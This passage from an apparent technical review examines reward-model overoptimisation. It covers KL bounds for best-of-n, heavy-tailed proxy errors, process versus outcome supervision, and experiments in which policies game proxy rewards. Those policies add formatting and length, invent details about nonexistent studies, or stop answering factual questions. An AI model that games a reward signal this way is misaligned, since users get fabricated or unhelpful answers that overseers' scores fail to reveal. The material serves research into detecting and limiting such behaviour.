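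The DeBERTa rows show a different result. Average accuracy fell far less with active selection for all three policies. The averages for Llama and Gemma are unreliable because a few collapsed runs dominate them (the standard deviations are 16 and 14 points), but Qwen's results vary much less between seeds and also show a smaller drop with active selection. In their abstract, Oh and colleagues write that active selection fails to prevent the loss of general ability, which is a harsher judgement than their numbers warrant. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that it may stabilise fragile training runs.

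A run can collapse and still get a high win rate from the reward model that judges it. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety, the answers shrank until all 16 answers checked were empty, while the win rate according to Beaver rose above 70 percent. The choice of judge mattered more in these experiments than the choice of pairs. Morimura and colleagues used the DeBERTa model that is the weak judge here as their gold reward, so their GPT-4o comparisons are the safer evidence for filtered DPO.

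Han and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict on careful selection, in a different setting. They assume that labels are expensive and that someone must choose all the pairs before seeing a single label. Under assumptions that include Bradley-Terry labels, they prove that with $n$ labelled pairs the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

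up to constants. The matrix $I$ measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to each direction in its parameters, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction. A good selection makes the expression small by spending labels on the directions that affect the outputs most. In practice they compute both matrices from the reference policy, since the best policy is unknown.

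In one test they trained GPT-2-large, a small, old model, on 175 pairs of film reviews. Their rule chose two of eight candidates for each prompt, and the resulting policies earned higher reward at a given KL divergence than policies trained on arbitrary pairs. Their selections also beat arbitrary ones on dialogue data, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, when they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs.

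Both results can hold. Offline selection has to get the most out of a fixed set of labels, whereas online DPO gets new samples from the current policy in every round, so a poor draw matters less. Oh and colleagues also tried only one active method, on policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and it scores pairs by a different criterion from the one Han and colleagues derive. Oh and colleagues' cost argument does apply to pairs that a reward model labels, because labelling another pair takes a fraction of a second and choosing which ones to label saves little.

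## What theory predicts when an imperfect score is optimised

### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Best-of-n changes which answers users receive, and KL divergence measures this change just as it measures the drift of a trained policy. If $\pi_n$ is the distribution of the answers that best-of-n returns, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, quotes this bound and credits it to Beirami and colleagues. It allows no movement at $n=1$, 0.64 nats at $n=4$, 3.17 at $n=64$ and 7.32 at $n=4{,}096$. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

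The bound follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be an answer's score quantile, so that $u=0.9$ means the answer scores higher than 90 percent of the policy's answers to that prompt. A single random answer is equally likely to land at any quantile. For the best of $n$ to land at $u$, one sample must land there and the other $n-1$ below it, which gives a density of $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

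$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact when no two samples tie. When the policy often produces identical answers, best-of-n moves the distribution less, because those answers get the same score and leave fewer distinct answers to choose from.

The bound depends only on $n$, so it is the same for a perfect scorer and a useless one. A developer can't tell from the 3.17-nat bound for best-of-64 whether the answers got better.

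### A flaw in the top few percent

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the quality of the selected answer through an identity that they credit to Khalaf and colleagues (2025):

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Here $V(n)$ is the expected true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at score quantile $u$.

Suppose $Q(u)=0.4+0.4u$ up to $u=0.98$ and $Q(u)=0.1$ above. Quality then rises with the score for the lowest-scoring 98 percent of answers, but the top 2 percent are mostly bad answers that the reward model overrates.

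| $n$ | Chance that the winner is in the top 2% | Quality | Quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.666 | 0.720 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.584 | 0.776 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.288 | 0.794 |

With 16 samples the user does slightly worse than with one, and with 64 the result is less than half as good. An ordinary test of the reward model could easily miss the flaw. Only 4 percent of random pairs contain an answer from the top 2 percent, so ranking accuracy would hardly fall.

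The value of one more sample has its own formula:

$$V(n+1)-V(n)=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $n$ samples all fall below quantile $u$ and the next one lands above it. An extra sample changes the selection only if it outscores the current best, and quality then rises or falls by the difference between the two. In the example, the fifth sample adds 0.0133 from the rising part of the curve and loses 0.0128 at the drop. The sixth adds 0.0094 and loses 0.0125, so the best choice is $n=5$.

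Gui and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, $V$ changes direction no more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ never falls, neither does $V$, and if $Q$ rises and then falls, $V$ has a single peak or declines from the start. A developer who knows that $Q$ rises and then falls can therefore stop adding samples as soon as one more doesn't raise $V$.

The relationship between reward score and true quality is hard to know. A flaw confined to the 0.1 percent of responses with the highest scores would affect only 6 percent of selections at $n=64$ but 63 percent at $n=1{,}000$. Finding that quality rises up to 64 samples is therefore no evidence that 1,000 would be safe.

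### The tail of the score error

Gui and colleagues study what happens as $n$ grows without limit. They model the score as $S=R+\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the true quality, assumed to be bounded, and $\varepsilon$ is an error independent of $R$. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Take the policy from the previous section that solves a problem one time in five, with $R=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reach a score $s$, a right answer needs an error of $s-1$ and a wrong answer needs an error of $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

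$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{p_\varepsilon(s-1)}{p_\varepsilon(s)}$$

where $p_\varepsilon$ is the density of the error. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for three kinds of error. The errors have different variances, so the trend along each row matters more than the comparison between rows.

| Error distribution | $s=2$ | $s=5$ | $s=10$ | $s=100$ | Limit |
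|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 53% | 96% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 20% |

A wrong answer needs one more unit of error than a right answer to reach the same score. Large Gaussian errors are so rare that, as the score rises, a wrong answer soon becomes an implausible explanation for it. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so one more unit of error is less likely by the same factor, $e\approx2.7$, however high the score. The Student-t distribution has heavy tails, which fall only as a power of the error. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no evidence about which kind of answer produced it.

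The general result uses the rate at which the log-density of the error falls, $-\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_\varepsilon(t)$. If this rate approaches $\lambda$ for large errors, the quality of the top-scoring answers approaches

$$m(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,e^{\lambda R}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]}$$

with the average taken over the policy's own answers. Gaussian errors have $\lambda=\infty$, which gives the highest quality the policy can produce. A Laplace error of scale $b$ has $\lambda=1/b$ and gives a plateau above the average. Heavy tails have $\lambda=0$, and the limit is the average quality of a random answer. In that last case, if any finite $n$ beats random selection, some finite $n$ is the best one.

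A reward model whose scores correlate more strongly with quality is still subject to this classification. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 answers at six levels of correlation between score and quality. When the errors followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the quality of the selected answer eventually fell at every level, and a higher correlation only made the fall later and smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality kept rising up to 512 answers, although the theory predicts an eventual fall there too. The advantage over random selection shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/\nu}$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $\nu$ the degrees of freedom. At $n=512$, this factor is 0.08 for $\nu=2.5$ and 0.81 for $\nu=30$.

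In this model, optimising a score with Gaussian errors is safe but improves answers slowly. For right-or-wrong answers, the remaining error rate shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$, so each further gain requires many more samples than the last.

### Noise that is larger for bad answers

The reassuring result for Gaussian errors holds only if the noise is the same size for good and bad answers. Suppose that, with the same policy, right answers still score one point higher on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1 while those of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2. The chance that an answer is right is then 33 percent at a score of 2, 17 percent at 3, 4 percent at 4 and 0.4 percent at 5. Selecting hard enough on this score therefore does far worse than random selection, which is right 20 percent of the time.

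This happens because very high scores come almost entirely from the group with the wider spread. In the log-likelihood, the difference in spread adds a term that grows with $s^2$, while the one-point advantage of right answers adds a term that grows only with $s$. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is Gaussian and its size depends on true quality, best-of-n approaches the quality level where the noise is largest as n grows, provided there is only one such level.

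In the simulations where noise shrank as quality rose, four of six settings showed a clear fall in quality within 512 samples. One of those four still had a ranking accuracy of 0.828, so selecting by score can do harm even when average accuracy is good.

It is easy to imagine a reward model with this pattern, because bad answers can go wrong in many unfamiliar ways, and a model trained mostly on plausible answers may score the rest erratically. But in tests on real answers, described in a later section, Gui and colleagues found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation.

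### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this kind of failure when the errors have heavy tails.

Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with a score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and that these extreme scores are all error. A new policy matches the reference policy 99 percent of the time and gives one of these overrated answers the other 1 percent. The overrated answers have an average score of $1.5t$, so the new policy's average score rises by about $0.015t$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $0.01\times\ln(t^3)$.

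| Threshold $t$ | KL divergence, at most | Gain in average score, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.41 | 15,000 |

The score gain grows in proportion to $t$, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of $t$, so for any fixed $\beta$ the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. True quality hardly changes, because 99 percent of the answers are the same as before. If the 1 percent share shrinks as $t$ grows, the KL divergence can even approach zero while the average score still rises without limit. In the closed form for the best policy, $Z(x)$ is then infinite and no best policy exists.

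With exponential tails, the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t/b}$. Moving a small share $q$ of the probability to answers scoring above $t$ then raises the expected score by about $qt$ and the KL penalty by about $\beta qt/b$, so the penalty outweighs the gain when $\beta$ is larger than $b$. With Gaussian tails, the penalty grows with $t^2$, so for any positive $\beta$ it outweighs the gain once $t is large enough. The KL penalty therefore works under conditions much like those that make best-of-n safe.

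A real language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, and a reward model gives each a finite score, so the average score can't grow forever. The construction still applies over whatever range the large errors cover. Within that range, KL divergence is a poor warning sign, because a policy at 0.4 nats could get its entire score gain from 1 percent of its answers.

### An error on a common answer

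In the cases so far, the overrated answers have been rare under the reference policy. Wahi gives an example in which a rare error and a common one can be compared exactly. A policy has five possible outputs, and two proxy rewards are wrong for different outputs.

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
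| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates d and e, which together make up 4 percent of the outputs. Proxy B overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of the outputs. The reference policy's average true quality is 0.3085. The next table gives the average true quality after optimisation, calculated from these figures, for best-of-n and for the best policy under a KL penalty.

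| Method | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.354 | 0.000 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.415 | 0.281 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.659 | 0.200 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.398 | 0.095 |

Under proxy A, moderate optimisation improves quality, but strong optimisation undoes much of the gain, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. Stopping at the right point more than doubles quality. Under proxy B, both methods reduce quality from the first step, so there is no right stopping point.

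Staying close to the reference policy doesn't help with proxy B. At $\beta=1$ the policy has moved only 0.017 nats from the reference and is already worse than it. A policy that gave the worthless output every time would be just $\ln 2=0.69$ nats away, because the reference policy already gives it half the time.

The direction of the first small step depends on a single quantity. When the KL penalty is very strong, true quality changes by approximately

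$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\hat R$ is the proxy reward and the covariance is taken over the reference policy's own outputs. It is $+0.103$ for proxy A and $-0.028$ for proxy B. A negative covariance means that even the gentlest optimisation lowers quality. A positive one promises a good start, but nothing about what comes later.

Wahi also derives what a limit on KL divergence guarantees. If the difference between the proxy and true quality varies over a range of width $M$, then moving the policy by $d$ nats changes the average difference by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. With $M=1$, this bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, 0.56 at best-of-4 and 1.26 at best-of-64. The last value exceeds the full range, so it rules out nothing. The bound also limits only the disagreement that optimisation adds, not the disagreement already present, which is large when the proxy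 misjudges a common output.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

An output has good coverage if the reference policy produces it often enough for selection to find it and for tests to reveal its score errors. Of the five outputs, c has better coverage than e because it appears about once in six samples, while e appears about once in 200.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies coverage and scaling. According to Gui and colleagues, it proposes a pessimistic selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, whose results don't get worse as the number of samples grows. Best-of-n is optimistic because it treats every high score as accurate, whereas pessimistic selection allows for the chance that a high score is an overestimate and gives the score less weight where there is less evidence for it.

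This simplified version illustrates the idea but is not their algorithm. Suppose the developer knows only the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's outputs, $\epsilon^2$. An output with probability $p$ contributes $p$ times its own squared error to that average, so its error can't exceed $\epsilon/\sqrt p$. A pessimistic developer subtracts this bound from each score and compares the reduced scores.

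For proxy A, the average squared error is 0.016. The corrected scores are 0.49 for c, 0.25 for d, 0.22 for b, $-0.18$ for a and $-0.78$ for e, so the rule picks c, the best output. The rule lowers e's score because e is so rare that a large error there would barely affect the average.

For proxy B the average squared error is 0.405. The corrected scores are about 0 for a and $-0.66$ or lower for everything else, so the rule picks the worst output. The rule favours common outputs over rare ones, which is the wrong correction when the error is on a common output. However, proxy B's flaw is much easier to find, because half of any random sample from the reference policy would show it. Proxy A would pass the same check unless the developer looked specifically at its highest scores.

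### Whether step labels carry more information

All these results take the reward model's errors as given. Training the reward model on labels for each step might reduce those errors. Theoretical results conflict on how many more examples a learner needs if it has only outcome labels.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, find no large gap. They model a solution as $H$ steps, in each of which the policy is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$ that earns a reward $r^*(s,a)$. With process supervision the learner sees every step's reward, while with outcome supervision it sees only the sum. Their method looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose totals best fit the observed totals, by least squares. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of any policy $\pi$ is then at most of the order of

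$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of solutions, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that generated the data.

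Fitting total rewards is enough, which is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel out. A learned reward function could be 0.5 too high on an early step and 0.5 too low on a later one and still give the right total. If the new policy took the early step without the later one, its estimated value would be wrong.

Jia and colleagues show that such cancellation can't be harmful when different solutions pass through the same state. Suppose two beginnings lead to a state and two endings lead out of it, and the data contain all four combinations. The errors cancel in all four only if both beginnings have the same error and both endings have the exact opposite error. They then cancel for every mixture of these beginnings and endings, so they do no harm.

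Jia and colleagues set out to exclude a gap that is exponential in $H$, so they call the two kinds of supervision equivalent up to polynomial factors. There can still be a polynomial gap. The number of solutions needed in their bound grows with $H^3$, a factor of 8,000 for a 20-step solution.

### Coverage when the state is a text

Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options at each, the data come from choosing at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy's solution appears in the data with probability $2^{-20}$, so the coverage coefficient for whole solutions is about a million. If the state records only which step comes next, each state-action pair the new policy uses is only twice as common under that policy as in the data, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}=2$.

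A language model's state is usually the whole text so far. Two different beginnings then never lead to the same state, so the argument about mixed beginnings and endings does not apply. The last state contains the entire solution, and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is again a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that the token-level coefficient essentially reduces to the one for whole solutions. Their guarantee is strongest for problems such as robotics, where many paths lead to the same state.

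This doesn't show that outcome labels are inadequate for language models, because an upper bound too loose to rule out a gap doesn't prove that one exists. Solutions with different wording can also have the same meaning, and a reward model that recognises this may behave as if it had merged states. The theorem doesn't establish how far actual models do this.

### An exponential gap under different assumptions

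*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by analysing how well final outcomes show whether an early step was good. It assumes that each later step shrinks the detectable difference between a good and a bad earlier state by a factor $\eta$ below 1. Over the $H-t$ steps that remain after step $t$, the evidence about that step therefore shrinks as $\eta^{H-t}$, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows exponentially with $H-t$.

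With $m$ examples and an initial signal strength of $\Delta^2$, his figures correspond to a critical horizon of about

$$H_{\mathrm{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(m\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Steps further than this from the end need more than $m$ examples. For $m=10{,}000$ and $\Delta^2=0.2$, this horizon is 47 steps if $\eta=0.85$ and 72 if $\eta=0.90$. At $\eta=0.85$, a step 100 places from the end would need about 57 million examples. A label part-way through restarts the decay, so with two evenly spaced step labels, the original 10,000 examples would be enough for every step of a 100-step solution.

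The horizon depends heavily on $\eta$. If any error in a solution is fatal and each later step is right 99 percent of the time, a bad state always leads to failure and a good state's chance of success falls by 1 percent per step, so $\eta=0.99$. The same formula then gives a horizon of about 750 steps. Blurring is much stronger when a policy often recovers from its mistakes, because good and bad early steps then lead to similar outcomes.

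Emadi's argument also concerns learning about a step from the outcomes that follow it, but a reward model can use the content of the step too. If it learns from short solutions that dividing by zero leads to failure, it may detect the same mistake at the start of a long one. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on outcomes, and its scores agreed better with human judgements of steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. This suggests that such generalisation happens, at least on grade-school problems.

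Emadi says his setting falls outside that of Jia and colleagues because coverage in his setting worsens exponentially with the number of steps, so the two results are compatible.

### A separation claim whose proof fails

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims an intermediate gap, with learning to verify an $n$-step solution taking about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels (6.7 times for 20 steps). The claim assumes "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two generators can produce the same final answers while reasoning differently.

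The proof doesn't establish this. With $T$ examples, the main text puts the error with step labels at no more than about $n\ln(T/n)/T$ and the error with outcome labels at no less than about $n\ln(T)/T$, apart from a common factor. For $n=20$ and $T=10{,}000$, these differ by a factor of 1.5. The full proof in the appendix uses a weaker lower bound and shows only that the ratio of outcome-label error to step-label error is at least on the order of $1/\ln T$. This bound shrinks as $T$ grows, so it is consistent with no gap. The appendix then states a different rate, $T/\log T$, which depends on the number of examples instead of the number of steps.

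The set-up also does not match the argument for the gap. Guo's verifier only has to decide whether a solution reaches the right answer, which is exactly what an outcome label records, while the argument assumes that the learner must also find the faulty step.

Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where the formula predicts 5.4 for solutions of average length. This is some evidence that step labels reduced the number of examples needed in that experiment, but a ratio at one average length can't confirm how the gap grows with $n$. Even a correct proof wouldn't contradict Jia and colleagues, as Guo points out, because their result allows polynomial gaps and $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

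### The assumptions that divide the results

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi | Guo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | a good policy | judging individual steps | predicting whether a solution is right |
| Outcome label | sum of the step rewards | success or failure at the end | final answer right or wrong |
| Key condition | bounded coverage of states and actions | each step blurs earlier differences | same answers through different reasoning |
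| Gap | at most polynomial | exponential beyond the horizon | $n/\ln n$ claimed, not proved |

Coverage is the most important difference for language models, but the meaning of a step label also matters. In Jia and colleagues' theorem, the step rewards add up to the outcome. Answers graded right or wrong can fit this form if the last step earns 1 or 0 and all the others earn 0. But those rewards don't show which intermediate steps are valid, so recovering them perfectly would not produce the kind of PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels.

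Jia and colleagues also prove a result that applies to rollout labels: the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. For text, where each step extends the solution, the advantage of a step is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. Summing these differences over a solution cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final outcome minus the starting chance.

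Adding up the chances themselves doesn't have this property. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5. One solution goes through 0.3 and 0.4 and ends right, at 1, while another goes through 0.9 and 0.9 and ends wrong, at 0. The chances after each step sum to 1.7 and 1.8, so the wrong solution scores higher, whereas the advantages sum to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the chances directly, through what reinforcement learning calls the Q-function, can lead to a worse policy.

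The advantage result preserves the original objective, including its failure to penalise some errors. In the earlier four-solution example, solution B reaches the right answer through a faulty step, so its advantages have the same total as those of the sound solution A. A human label on the faulty step would distinguish the two, however many outcome labels the learner already had.

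## Experiments that measure the damage against a gold reward

The theory in the previous section gives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score does harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reward models meet those conditions. Most of these experiments copy the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which a gold reward model labels the training data for a smaller proxy reward model. Researchers then optimise a policy on the proxy and track its scores from both models.

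### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion, all built on GPT-3 models. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold model and kept a tenth for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each proxy, separately with best-of-n and with PPO without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

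Two short formulas fit the gold curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measure the gold reward $R$ as the gain over that policy:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ describes how fast the improvement turns into a loss. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain under best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula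 can't hold at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then drew up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the gold reward well. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to data already collected.

$\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of proxy parameters grew, while $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ hardly changed. In the best-of-n formula, halving $\beta$ at the same $\alpha$ doubles both the highest gain and the distance at which it occurs. More labelled pairs also helped, but only above roughly 2,000, because proxies with less data ranked responses barely better than chance. Using four times as many different pairs improved the results, but going over the same pairs four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but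 its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These curves are also evidence about the error distributions in the previous section. If quality and error were independent and Gaussian, the expected gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy reward (half, if their variances were equal) and would never fall. The measured fall therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

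Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same change in reward. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, though it is reasonable for following a single one.

### DPO overoptimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is also vulnerable to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the DPO loss with $(u_\theta-1)^2$ and $\max(0,\,1-u_\theta)$ respectively. They used seven values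 of the KL strength $\beta$ to let the policies drift by different amounts. In place of a gold model, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. IPO probably did better because its loss has a target margin of 1 and reduces margins that exceed it. SLiC also stops increasing the margin at 1, but it doesn't reduce larger margins, and its results resembled those of DPO.

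The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits them about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which curve is right.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which doesn't determine how much probability a policy gives to answers that annotators never judged. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two 40 percent each and the third 20 percent, and annotators split evenly between the first two. A policy that keeps these probabilities has the same DPO loss as one that gives the first two answers 5 percent each and the third 90 percent, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers annotators compared. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three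 methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

The usual training statistics are poor predictors of this decline. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implicit reward ranked preference pairs was barely correlated or uncorrelated with the win rate. The win rate still rose and then fell with a version of DPO that corrects for length, so longer summaries can't be the only cause.

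### Two equally accurate proxies

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the gold-reward design with newer models and tighter controls. The title borrows an economic term for income with no real value behind it, which they apply to proxy reward without matching gold reward. Their policies and proxies are Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The proxies trained on answers drawn equally from all three families. The Qwen proxy learned faster than the others, so they trained it on only 3,000 pairs, compared with 20,000 for the Llama proxy. The two proxies used for reinforcement learning then ranked held-out pairs with the same accuracy, 79.8 percent.

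The gold reward is the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Wang, Du and colleagues express every score in standard deviations of the starting policies' answers, so proxy and gold gains have the same unit. They then report the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't match:

$$\text{unmatched share}=1-\frac{\Delta\,\text{gold}}{\Delta\,\text{proxy}}$$

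A share of 41 percent means the gold reward rose by 0.59 for every 1.00 rise in the proxy reward. A negative share means the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.

They optimised each policy by taking the best of up to 256 samples and, separately, by 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.005. Best-of-256 can move a policy by at most 4.5 nats, so they compared the two methods at 4 nats.

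| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

At 4 nats, reinforcement learning wasted a smaller share of the proxy gain than best-of-n selection in three of the four cases, although the reinforcement learning estimates are uncertain by about 10 points either way. The wasted shares were much larger at the end of training because the policies had moved further, to between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points after 600 steps. Best-of-n would need about $10^{49}$ samples to reach even 112 nats.

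The gold reward levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unmatched share grew from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at the end. The policies from that pairing were still better than their starting policy, with two judges from the Gemma family preferring their answers 66.6 percent of the time on average.

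Wang, Du and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse, but the evidence is weak. When they reduced the penalty to 0.001 in a single exploratory run, the gold reward fell by 0.067 from its peak, a drop within the range seen in the main runs.

Training the proxy on more data greatly reduced the damage. In best-of-64, the average unmatched share was 42 percent for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25 percent for 20,000 and 17 percent for 80,000. Using a proxy from the same family as the policy made little difference. Proxies scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high before optimisation, but optimisation didn't increase this bias.

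### What the policies learned from each proxy

Wang, Du and colleagues wrote programs that each remove one feature from an answer and leave the rest of the text alone, to find out which features earned the unmatched reward. If removing the headings and bullet points lowers the proxy score more than the gold score, then formatting earned some of that reward.

When a Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the increase in proxy reward that the gold reward did not match. Formatting's contribution was still negative at step 100, so the policy learned the habit during training. Best-of-n selection with the same proxy produced no such effect. It can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes, whereas each reinforcement learning update makes the rewarded feature more common in the next batch of samples. With the Llama proxy, formatting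 contributed at most 4 percent, and lists of outside resources contributed about 5 percent.

Together, the removable features explained between 6 and 30 percent of the unmatched reward. Length was associated with 14 to 30 percent, though this estimate overlaps with formatting. The rest had to come from what the answers claimed, so Wang, Du and colleagues asked the models two more sets of questions. One had 300 factual questions with known answers. The other was about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist, for which the honest answer is that the model can't verify them.

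| Policy | Training | Correct | No answer given | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | On the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | On the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | On the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | On the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

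Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time. Those trained on the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. The two proxies had the same ranking accuracy but led to nearly opposite faults, and both lowered the number of correct answers.

The result for invented details is less dramatic than it looks, because both starting policies already invented details in over 80 percent of cases. The change under the Llama proxy is much larger. The policy trained against that proxy answers only 2 percent of simple factual questions correctly, even though its proxy reward went up.

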